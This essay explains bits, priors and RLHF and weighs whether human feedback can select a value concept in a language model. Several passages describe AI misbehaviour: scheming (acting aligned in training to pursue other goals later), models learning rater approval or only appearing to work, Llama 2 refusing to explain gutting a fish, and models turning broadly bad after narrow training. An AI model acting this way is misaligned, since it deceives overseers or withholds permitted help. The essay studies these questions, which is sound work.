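# How much information human feedback carries, and how much it takes to pick out a value concept

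## What a bit measures, and why the count depends on the list of candidates

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, most of it written by people. A network that does this well develops internal representations of many of the ideas people use when they write, such as that a passage is in French, that a reply is rude, or that a plan would hurt someone. Some researchers think it also represents something close to human values. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and developers of language models do much of that work with human feedback, meaning people's judgements about which outputs are good.

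If the model already has a concept of what people value, feedback only has to pick out that concept from the model's other concepts, rather than build it. An optimistic argument in alignment is that a modest amount of feedback should be enough, because picking one item from even a long list takes little information. Critics reply that the amount is small only if you already assume that the right concept is easy to reach. Knowing how this information is measured helps in assessing both arguments.

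### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information is measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set aside what messages mean because what matters to an engineer is that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". How much information a message carries therefore depends on what else it could have been. When all the messages are equally likely, Shannon measures the information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages.

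Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, explains the bit with a traveller who does not know the way. An instruction to go left or right at a fork carries one bit, because it halves the number of destinations the traveller can still reach. Three forks in a row lead to eight destinations, so picking one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of destinations the instructions can distinguish, so 10 bits cover 1,024 destinations, 20 cover about a million and 30 about a billion.

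Stone warns against confusing a bit with a binary digit, the 0 or 1 that a computer stores. He compares the digit to a pint bottle, which can hold anything from nothing to a pint. A rater's thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one binary digit to store, but the less predictable it is, the more bits it carries.

An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, called its surprisal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.469 bits per flip. This is the coin's entropy, which measures an observer's uncertainty before the flip. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

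Feedback is usually only a clue to the thing one wants to know. Mutual information measures how good the clue is: it is the average drop in uncertainty about X on learning Y, or

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose that half of the remaining candidates predict a "yes" from a rater and the other half a "no". A rater who never errs supplies 1 bit. A rater who gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten supplies 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and a choice among 1,024 equal candidates then takes about 19 answers at the very least, where the perfect rater needed 10. If all the remaining candidates predict the same answer, the question supplies nothing, however carefully the rater responds.

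### What the prior does to the count

The prior is the probability that a learner gives each candidate before any feedback arrives. A statistician can write it down as a list of numbers. For a neural network, which has no such list, "prior" means the network's built-in tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others when several fit the training data.

Singling out a candidate c takes about

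−log₂ P(c) bits,

where P(c) is the prior probability of c. The reasoning is the traveller's, with probability in place of roads. Each bit of feedback removes half of the probability still in play. After k bits a share of 2^−k is left, and c stands alone once that share has shrunk to P(c), which happens at k = −log₂ P(c). If there are N candidates and each has probability 1/N, the formula becomes log₂ N. Otherwise the length of the list does not settle the count.

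The two figures can be far apart. In a list of 1,024 equally likely candidates, identifying the target takes 10 bits. If the target instead starts with a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit. If it starts at one in 2^40, roughly one in a trillion, it takes 40 bits, even though the list is the same length. In that last case, the wrong candidates share nearly all the probability equally, and identifying any one of them would take about 10 bits. The average over the whole prior, called its entropy, is therefore also about 10 bits, about 30 fewer than the target requires.

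The formula also needs the word "about" because evidence often makes wrong candidates unlikely without ruling them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *How much evidence does it take* (2007). A lottery has 131,115,985 possible tickets, a little under 2^27. A black box beeps every time someone enters the winning combination and one time in four for a losing one, so each beep provides 2 bits of evidence. With 27 bits, the odds that a ticket is the winner are only roughly even, because on average one losing ticket would also pass a test that strong. With 28 bits the odds rise to 2 to 1, and with 34 bits the chance of error falls below 1%. Being 99% sure therefore takes about seven bits more than −log₂ P(c), whether the list has a thousand candidates or a billion. Those seven bits are few compared with the number a bad prior can add.

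### From a trillion bits to a few dozen

A prior requires a list of candidates, and the choice of list can change the number of bits by a factor of billions. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* shows this for concepts in the machine-learning sense, where a concept is a rule that sorts every possible object into members and non-members.

His example, adapted from a textbook, is "good days on which to play tennis". The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, while temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, which makes 24 possible days. A restricted learner considers only rules that fix some of these attributes and leave the others open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind". There are 108 of them, and the rule that no day is good makes 109. An unrestricted learner considers every possible set of days, and there are 2^24 of those, or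 16,777,216. The gap widens quickly as attributes are added to the description:

| What describes an object | Possible objects | Cost of a restricted rule | Cost of an arbitrary concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, temperature, humidity, wind | 24 | 6.8 bits | 24 bits |
| The same, plus water temperature | 48 | 8.3 bits | 48 bits |
| Forty yes/no attributes | 2^40 | 63.4 bits | 2^40 bits, about 1.1 trillion |

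If every concept on the list is equally likely, another yes/no attribute adds about 1.6 bits to the number needed to pick out a restricted rule, but doubles the number needed to pick out an arbitrary concept. With forty attributes, there are 2^(2^40) possible concepts. According to the post, the restricted learner needs 64 examples if each one eliminates half of the remaining rules. The unrestricted learner would have to see every possible object.

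The unrestricted learner needs a trillion examples even though each one cuts its list of concepts exactly in half, which is as much as a yes/no label can do. After any number of examples, half of the remaining concepts include the next unseen object and half exclude it, so the learner has no basis for predicting that object's label. The restricted learner can generalise because its format ruled out nearly all concepts before it saw any examples. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", the machine-learning term for whatever inclines a learner towards some rules before it sees any data.

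Restricting the list of candidates risks excluding the target. In the tennis example, "sunny or warm" fits the data, but no rule in the restricted format can express it. A target missing from the list has P(c) = 0, so −log₂ P(c) is infinite and no amount of feedback will find it.

A dictionary is a restricted list too. Someone who owns a dictionary of a million entries needs 20 bits to learn which entry a friend has in mind, and with a billion entries they would need 30. Those bits identify a concept without describing it. Shannon mentions the commercial telegraph codes of his day, in which a group of four or five letters stood for a common word or phrase. Five letters hold at most 23.5 bits, which was enough because sender and receiver already had the same codebook. A language model's equivalent of the codebook is what it has learned from vast amounts of text. Nobody knows exactly how many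 entries it has, but if all entries are equally likely, misjudging their number by a factor of a thousand changes the count by only 10 bits.

### How human feedback reaches a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a language model on people's feedback. Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it emerged for tasks where it is hard to write down a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Human raters then compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. The developers train another network, the reward model, on these comparisons until it can score new outputs roughly as the raters would. Finally, a reinforcement-learning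 algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher, which reinforces whatever the reward model's scores track.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects comparisons to scores. It gives every output a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of an AI system's behaviour, likens this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of reward.

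Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model to minimise −log P of the raters' choices. This is surprisal again, usually in natural logarithms instead of bits. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance, the loss is equivalent to 0.15 bits when the rater picks A and 3.32 bits when the rater picks B, as with the biased coin.

Training discards much of the rater's judgement. Raters for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that almost everyone trains only on which output won. The single score then combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, and is also affected by the rater's psychology and the layout of the screen. Lambert also objects that preferences change over time and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the pattern.

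As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The reward model computes its score from such a list by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding the products. With activations (2, −1, 0.5) and weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the total is 1.6. Each list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The weights define a direction in that space, and the total measures how far the point lies along it. A network represents rudeness as a direction if some set of weights gives a high total for rude text and a low one for polite text, across many kinds of text.

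The reward model that Lambert describes computes a total of this sort. A linear layer, which is a set of weights, turns the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of an output into one number. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, fitting a reward model would amount to choosing a direction, and the right one would be the direction of the value concept, which corresponds to what people value.

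Training normally changes the rest of the network as well, and human values may not lie along one direction as neatly as rudeness might. A weight can also take any value on a continuous scale, and Stone explains that specifying such a value exactly takes infinitely many bits. Picking out a direction with a finite number of bits therefore requires either a finite list of directions or a stated precision.

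Both sides can accept the formula and agree that picking out one of a billion equally likely concepts takes 30 bits. They disagree about P(c) for the value concept, which depends on whether a network that has learned from human text is about as likely to settle on what people value as on anything else it represents, or far less likely. It could be far less likely if a rival such as "what raters approve of" fits the same feedback and is easier to learn.

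## The case that a small amount of feedback is enough

Optimists think that training on human text does most of the work of alignment before anyone gives feedback. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model cannot predict human text well without learning what humans value.
2. Training can select a concept that the model has learned, without building it again.
3. Selecting a concept takes far less information than specifying it from scratch.
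4. Human feedback supplies more information than selection takes.

If all four hold, ordinary feedback is enough to make a model act on human values. One commenter on Jessica Taylor's post *A case for AI alignment being difficult* made most of this argument, saying that the base model (the model before any training on feedback) already represents human values very well, so they "merely have to be given primacy". The commenter made an exception for an arbitrary morality absent from human writing. In that case, feedback would have to supply the concept as well as select it.

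### Why a model would learn what people value

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) asks whether AI could turn out aligned if developers carry on with deep learning as they have been. He first imagines a molecule-by-molecule computer simulation of some people. The simulation could predict everything those people do, so in one sense it contains their values, but nobody could give those values to an AI as a target because nothing in the simulation marks which patterns of molecules they are. Wentworth calls this missing information the embedding, and by "pointing to" human values he means specifying it.

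Real networks seem to do better than the simulation. Many networks trained only to predict have a simple embedding of "tree", such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't matter at a distance because noise in between wipes out their effects. The simulation tracks them anyway, but a network has far too little capacity for that, so it has to use summaries. This would explain why networks with different designs and training data end up with similar concepts.

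Human values are less obviously a natural abstraction. Yudkowsky has described them as a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, and a network seems unlikely to summarise such a jumble neatly. Wentworth replies that the biology of a tree is also a jumble, yet "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He expects "human" to be one too, and thinks values are a separable part of the information in that concept, roughly as branching patterns are in the concept of a tree. He gives a 70% chance that neural networks and similar systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his doubt is about whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the question.

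Wentworth later narrowed the claim. He wrote in an online discussion that he had communicated it poorly in the 2020 post. He endorsed the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, but said he was agnostic about whether the values themselves are. The inputs are the things people care about, such as friends or forests, and the values determine how much each matters. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explains that a person's values take their inputs from that person's model of the world. The world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone had the concept, so people's values cannot be about quantum fields.

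This affects how many bits feedback must supply. A model might already have concepts of friends and forests but no concept of how people weigh them against each other. Feedback would then have to specify the weighing, which would take more bits than selecting a concept the model already has. The 70% was given for the earlier, stronger claim, so we can't assume it applies here.

Another participant in that discussion suggested that a concept can be natural in a stronger or a weaker sense. Most civilisations would come up with the concept of a sphere on their own. Few would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any aliens who dealt with humans would soon have a shorthand for it. Human values may be natural in this weaker sense. That would be enough for the optimists, because a language model trained on human text learns almost entirely from humans.

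They can also point to how models behave. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* says that OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow people's directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well, and concludes that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky, should probably think alignment is easier than they had expected. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so its behaviour is some evidence both that the model learned a value concept and that feedback can select it. It is weaker evidence about unusual situations, where what people value and what they would approve of are more likely to differ.

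### Why selection should be cheap

Writing out what people want is hard even for a narrow task. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asks why people cannot just tell an AI system which outcomes they want. Wentworth imagines someone asking for a way to make a material with unusual properties. That person also does not want the AI to cover the whole Earth in solar panels to power the process, but would probably never think to mention it. Wentworth says the list of such conditions is infinite.

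A model that already has the value concept also has those conditions, so nobody needs to list them. As with the telegraph codes, the number of bits needed to select the concept does not grow with the number of conditions it covers. This is why optimists expect selecting the concept to take far less information than specifying it.

Selection also means people do not have to describe their values, which Wentworth thinks they do badly. He suspects that people who call kale salad their favourite food are thinking about how the answer sounds, not what they enjoy. A rater can choose between two answers without having a theory of their own preferences. But comparisons do not remove the problem entirely, because someone who misreports their taste in food may also misjudge which of two answers is better.

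A little feedback may also be enough because some of a person's values can be predicted from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others. A model of how people think can therefore infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, someone who values their children's health, and believes that clean air protects it, will probably value clean air. Asking them about clean air would add little information, because the answer was predictable. If much of human value is connected like this, a learner could infer much of it even without a single ready-made value concept to select.

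Researchers might even be able to skip the feedback. Wentworth writes that if the network's embedding of human values turned out to be a few neurons, researchers could find those neurons and use them directly, and the alignment problem would be basically solved. He does not expect it to be that simple. Nobody yet knows what kind of mathematical object human values are, so researchers might look at the right neurons without recognising them.

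### How feedback can select the wrong concept

Wentworth is much more confident that a model will learn human values than that training will select them. No matter how developers collect people's judgements, the data is at best a proxy for what those people value. A learner that predicts the data perfectly has learned how the raters judge, including their mistakes.

He thinks this could still turn out well if the judgements are noisy enough to be consistent with both real human values and the process that produced them. A learner that starts from a pretrained model can then score well by using the model's existing concept of human values as a proxy for that process. With luck, it never learns to model the raters instead, which would score slightly better.

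For this to work, the data has to be good enough to lead the learner to human values but too poor to reveal how the raters differ from them. Wentworth says such data may not exist. He expects most objectives people use in practice to be so far from human values that even a little data would show the difference.

Some invented numbers show how the window works. Suppose a learner starts out 1,024 times as likely to settle on the value concept as on "what raters approve of", a head start of 10 bits. The two concepts disagree on one comparison in a hundred, and in those cases the raters choose according to the approval concept, except for random slips one time in ten. Each disagreement favours the approval concept by about 2.5 bits on average, so the head start is gone after four disagreements, or about 400 comparisons. If the raters slip four times in ten, it lasts for about 8,500 comparisons,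 but the learner also takes longer to rule out all the other concepts. In both cases, more feedback helps up to a point and then does harm. The premise that feedback supplies more information than selection takes does not account for this, because it treats all information as favouring the value concept.

If a model has a simple embedding of human values, Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that training on feedback will produce an aligned system. Multiplying by his 70% chance that the embedding exists gives 7–14%, in line with his estimate of about 10% for the whole path in the short term. His long-term estimate is perhaps half that. These are one researcher's judgements from 2020 and are not based on experiments, but they show that someone sympathetic to the argument thought the training step was its weakest part.

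Wentworth's estimate allows for trial and error. Developers can try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, which could fix some bad choices of objective. But this selection also favours systems that only appear to work, because developers are again relying on a proxy, in this case their own impressions. Wentworth expects this kind of deception, which he says need not be intentional, to be the main way the approach fails.

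He takes the path seriously despite the low odds because success would be so valuable. The AI would have a basically correct model of human values and act on it, so people could use it to help design the next system without small errors growing from one generation to the next. However, they could not be sure that they had succeeded.

### Whether values are harder to point to than other things

Much of what a model learns is complicated, and developers routinely get it to use that knowledge. If values are no different, this is a strong precedent for the optimists' view. People argued over this in the comments on Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, which sets out a view she drew mainly from Yudkowsky.

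Taylor assumes that the human brain contains one or more systems that approximately maximise some measure of how good things are, and she defines human values as what those systems aim for. She gives two reasons why it is hard to make an AI pursue these values. First, an AI may use different concepts from ours, though she allows that training on human data could bring the two closer. Second, many values refer to the person who has them. For example, Alice wants good food in her own stomach. If Bob copied that goal word for word, he would fill his own stomach, so to help her he has to translate it into a goal about Alice. People do this easily for food, but Taylor thinks it is harder for something like taste in art, and that nobody has worked out the general theory.

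The commenter who wrote that values only need primacy was unconvinced by the second reason. The commenter argued that any serious AI would understand that different people want things for themselves, and that hardly anyone has trouble with this except when trying to turn it into mathematics. Taylor replied that such an AI would know but not care. Even if some part of the AI understood Alice's goal perfectly, someone would still have to specify that the AI should pursue it.

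Another commenter then asked why specifying values should be hard if the model already has the information. With unsupervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, the best way to get a pointer to something is often to train on a broader task that includes it and then specialise. The commenter saw no reason values should be harder to point to than much more complicated real-world tasks.

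The reply was that values lack ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check against. Anyone can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but values are states of mind, so it is hard to design a task that rewards a system for reporting its true estimate of them. The commenter answered that people can tell a great deal about values, and that children must somehow learn them from examples. Humans have produced both Jains and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time, so most of their values are probably not built in. The commenter suggested gathering a large dataset of human preferences and training a model to predict people's judgements.

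Taylor agreed that this would work if "human values" meant what people would say about their values in different situations. But people misrepresent what they want, and she thought that people acting for themselves would not want an AI that optimises for human approval to control the future. In her view, children learn what they are supposed to say about values, but also have a built-in sense of what to aim for that is harder to fake. A third commenter thought that Taylor and Yudkowsky overestimate how much evolution built in, and that what people really want is shaped by what they learn from others.

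This last disagreement directly affects the number of bits needed. If people's values are largely what they would endorse in words, human text is full of them and a rater's judgement is good evidence. If values are instead the goals of some system in the brain, regardless of what people say, text records them less directly. Where those goals differ from what people endorse, a rater's judgement may favour the wrong one. Dishes are a poor comparison in that case, because a broken plate looks broken whatever anyone says about it.

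Later in the thread, Taylor wrote that she did not see much of an alignment problem for language models, because they approximate human agency and share human concepts. She thought people could probably give good enough feedback if they took long enough and had help from other models. She expected more trouble from later systems that gain an advantage by using better concepts than humans have.

Other commenters suggested that developers start with an easier target, an AI that does what its user means and checks when it is unsure, and leave the full content of human values for later. One of them thought this target would still be hard to convey through rewards alone, but fairly easy to convey to a system that understands instructions in plain language.

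### Why the cost depends on the learner

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar point with Wentworth in a discussion of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. The problem is to find what, in the world or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the things people care about. Ngo thought that an English sentence would be enough to identify a concept for an advanced AI, and that making the AI care about the concept was a different problem. He imagined a person talking with an alien about happiness until they both understood the human concept in the same way. The alien might still not care whether humans were happy.

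Ngo argued that if a pointer also has to get the AI to act, what counts as a pointer will vary enormously. He described four aliens. The first already obeys any command it understands, so a precise sentence is enough. The second learns from rewards and needs a few labelled examples. The third would acquire human values only through neurosurgery, so its pointer is a particular cluster of neurons. The fourth would acquire them only after millennia of artificial selection. Ngo said that at that point "pointer" was starting to mean a whole alignment scheme.

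Wentworth answered that all four cases involve essentially the same problem of how to point to the intended thing and nothing else. The sentence has to cover everything the first alien would not guess, and the labelled examples have to reward the right thing in every respect that matters. He considered the alien that needs millennia of selection to be the labelled-examples case again, "with weaker implicit priors".

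That reply implies that the number of bits needed depends on the learner. The two aliens could see the same examples of the same concept, with the same labels from the same people. If one starts with a prior of one in eight on the intended concept, it needs 3 bits, which three perfectly informative examples could provide, while if the other starts at one in 2^1,000,000, it needs a million bits. It therefore makes no sense to ask how many bits it takes to point to human values without specifying the learner.

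Understanding a concept doesn't determine the number either. All four aliens might understand happiness equally well, but the prior that matters is each one's tendency to make happiness a target of its behaviour. A language model's ability to discuss ethics fluently shows that the value concept may be on its list, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely training is to settle on that concept.

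The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that selection takes little feedback. Many critics grant that a capable model will learn what humans value. Selection is possible even for the alien that needs millennia, so whether human feedback is enough depends on how much is needed. Optimists expect a language model to resemble the alien that needs a few examples, because a concept with a simple embedding should be easy for training to find.

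## The case that the count leaves out the hard part

Picking one concept out of a billion takes 30 bits only if every concept is equally likely to become the one that drives behaviour. Critics object that training makes some concepts more likely than others. Nobody has measured how much prior probability it gives the value concept.

### When a rival concept starts ahead

Feedback shifts the odds between the value concept and a rival, such as "what raters approve of", only where the two predict different answers:

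odds after feedback = odds before feedback × P(feedback | value concept) / P(feedback | rival concept).

If the value concept and a rival agree on every comparison, feedback leaves the odds between them unchanged. Suppose training gives the value concept a prior of 2^−30 and the rival 2^−20. Even after feedback has eliminated every other concept, the rival is still 1,024 times as likely, which leaves the value concept with a probability of about 0.1%. More comparisons of the same kind would not change that. If training instead made 2^30 concepts equally likely, 29 bits of feedback would narrow them to the value concept and its rival, but the feedback could not supply the last bit needed to choose between them.

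A rival concept that sometimes disagrees with the value concept can lose its lead, provided the raters side with the value concept in those cases. This takes longer when such cases are rarer.

A commenter on Wentworth's talk *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* argued that if you generated programs at random and kept those that run, pass some tests and look to a human reader as if they sort lists, most of them still would not sort. One might fail only on lists containing the number 84, and no quantity of tests without an 84 would reveal this. The commenter thought that running an AI in a simulation to see whether it misbehaves has the same weakness. People can be confident that a simple program sorts if it passes a good range of tests, because a prior in favour of simple programs rules out the one that fails on 84. But the commenter did not know what the equivalent would be for a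 plan that is supposed to respect human values.

Neural networks also tend towards simple rules, but researchers disagree about the details. Training starts with random values for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. It then changes them in small steps that reduce the network's errors, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In the comments on his talk, Wentworth cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the result is close to a random pick from all the parameter settings that fit the data. If so, a concept's prior is roughly the share of parameter settings in which that concept drives the network's behaviour. Simple rules have a large share because they leave many parameters free to take any value. The commenter he was answering expected training to favour solutions that are easy to reach and that survive small changes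 to the parameters, which could rank the concepts differently.

### Getting bits that are about human values

Wentworth's summary of the talk describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow down a search. A commenter thought this missed the difficulty. Anyone who points a camera at the modern world, or reads the internet, collects information about human values, but in the commenter's view nobody knows how to use it to give an AI any particular goal.

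Wentworth answered that a bit is by definition the ability to cut a search space in half, so data that people cannot use to narrow the search for human values contains no information about those values. The commenter replied that information is an upper bound on what the receiver learns, not a lower bound. Channel capacity is the most information a noisy channel can carry per use. It limits how many different messages a sender can get across, but it does not guarantee that the receiver learns anything, for example when two people on a perfect phone line share no language.

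Wentworth then restated the problem, writing that Shannon's formula measures how much information there is, not what it is about, and that the difficulty is less a shortage of bits than "getting bits which are actually 'about' 'human values'". He considered this the same as the pointers problem, which, in his notes for *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*, he calls the single most important barrier to alignment.

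A million pairwise comparisons carry at most a million bits, and some of those may reflect the raters' taste in prose or their habit of picking the answer on the left. So when optimists say that feedback supplies more information than it takes to pick out a value concept, they are comparing the amount needed with the most that feedback could supply.

The talk also includes a rough estimate of how complex human values are, which shows how a small count can leave out information an AI would still need. The human genome is small, so whatever people do not learn from their surroundings must be fairly simple. Wentworth distinguishes values, which he agrees are complex, from the generators of values, which take in a lifetime of experience and produce them. If researchers found the generators, they could give an AI similar experience and let it reconstruct the values. One commenter objected that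 he had discarded too many genes as mere biology. A thyroid disorder, for example, changes a person's mood and so affects the values they express. Others thought he left out too much of culture. Even if the generators take few bits to describe, the AI also needs the right experience, and someone has to decide which experience that is.

### What behaviour reveals about values

A rater's choice is behaviour, and people sometimes choose badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could work out a person's values from behaviour without knowing how rational the person is.

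They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to what the person values. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A pair fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. They prove that any reward function still fits the behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

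Take a man who smokes every day and says he wants to stop. All of these pairs fit:

| What he values | How he pursues it |
|---|---|
| His health | Imperfectly, because cravings often win |
| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he valued |
| Doing exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Doing anything except what he does | As badly as possible |
| Ruining his health | With the mistakes of the first row reversed |

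His statement that he wants to stop does not decide between them, because making the statement is also behaviour.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any fitting pair is enough to compute π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows of the table each need little more than π and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum. The pair in the last row is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the first. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

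The remaining step, that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a sensible pair must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the size of effects like these in every situation. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, though cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds about it. The result depends on the programming language too, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

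Under this prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability. If the sensible pair needs 1,000 more bits than a degenerate one, it starts out 2^1000 times less likely, and no observation can change that ratio because both pairs predict the same behaviour. This is the most extreme form of the problem of the rival that agrees with all the feedback. To solve it, the observer needs beliefs that observation alone cannot supply, about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions.

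RLHF makes such an assumption through the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters tend to choose the output with the higher reward. If you reverse the sign of every reward and assume that raters tend to choose the lower one, each comparison has exactly the same probability as before. Developers rule out the reversed version when they choose the formula, and few people would object. But the formula also treats every error as random. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fitted rewards will be higher for confident answers, as if the raters valued confidence itself.

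One reply to the theorem is that a pretrained model already contains the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share normative assumptions. Human writing is full of these judgements. Novels describe characters who give in to temptation, and people write to advice columns about choices they regret. A model that predicts this text well has probably learned to interpret the smoker's behaviour as people do. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, who was not discussing the theorem, thought RLHF gets models to follow people's stated values fairly well, even in cases unlikely to have appeared in their training, though the models can be overzealous.

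This is a good answer to the theorem as a claim about what a model can learn, since the model no longer relies on simplicity alone, but it does not settle what feedback will select. A model trained on human text has learned many sets of normative assumptions, including those of an economist, a priest and a smoker, and something has to determine which set it uses. Training may also fail to use what the model has learned about human error. Even if the model can detect that a confident tone misled a rater, training on that rater's choice still rewards the tone.

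### Which concept, its sign and its role

For a value concept to do any good, training has to select it over its rivals, push behaviour towards it rather than away from it, and give it control over what the model does. The 30 bits cover only the choice of concept. If both directions are equally likely at the start, picking the right one takes one more bit, which raters can easily supply if their choices track quality at all. Nobody has a figure for what it takes to give the concept control.

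Some evidence suggests that models have a general direction for good and bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had trained to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. If narrow training in bad behaviour has such wide effects, training in good behaviour might too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the result minor good news and think it means relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected.

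They doubt that the direction represents real goodness. Many things correlate with goodness but sometimes differ from it, and they suggest that this direction may give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, as an example of poor judgement about trade-offs because it refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. The refusal shows that at least one model had learned a crude version of propriety, but it is weak evidence about what newer models have learned.

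Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. ChatGPT, for example, has told people not to encourage someone who is psychotic and then done it itself. They compare the characters a model plays to masks, and argue that what matters is the machinery that selects the mask. They think nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues a particular one of its concepts, especially as it becomes smarter and meets very different situations.

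Skeptics also point out that a little tuning can make the same model claim to hold good values or bad ones. This supports the optimists' view that selecting good behaviour in familiar settings takes little feedback. But if a few bits are enough to make a value concept guide the model's behaviour, a similar number may be enough to undo that.

### Whether counting predicts what training finds

Pessimists also argue by counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Pessimists argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI will probably end up with a goal that isn't.

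Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI acts aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, argued that a schemer could have almost any goal and still earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" schemers for training to find. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both.

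Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so specifying an arbitrary table of answers takes about 14.3 bits per problem, or 1.4 billion bits in total. The network was trained on 992 problems, whose answers supplied about 14,000 bits. If every table had started out equally likely, those answers would have given no information about the unseen problems, as with the unrestricted learner in the tennis example. The network generalised anyway, so nearly all the information needed to pick out the right table must have come from its prior.

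Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers rewarded failure on a separate set of examples and found networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but close to chance on new data. In one case, many such networks lay near the path that ordinary training took, but training still ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

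Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its answers depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you count the faces of a die, each has a probability of one sixth, but if you count every orientation in which the die could come to rest, it should usually end up balanced on an edge or corner.

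Several critics of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought the essay had missed their argument. In the comments, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote that it might refute a simpler argument that some people make, but not his. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that a proper count is consistent with a preference for simplicity, because a simple rule takes up only a few bits of a program and leaves the rest free, so many programs implement it. By this count, networks should generalise, and they do.

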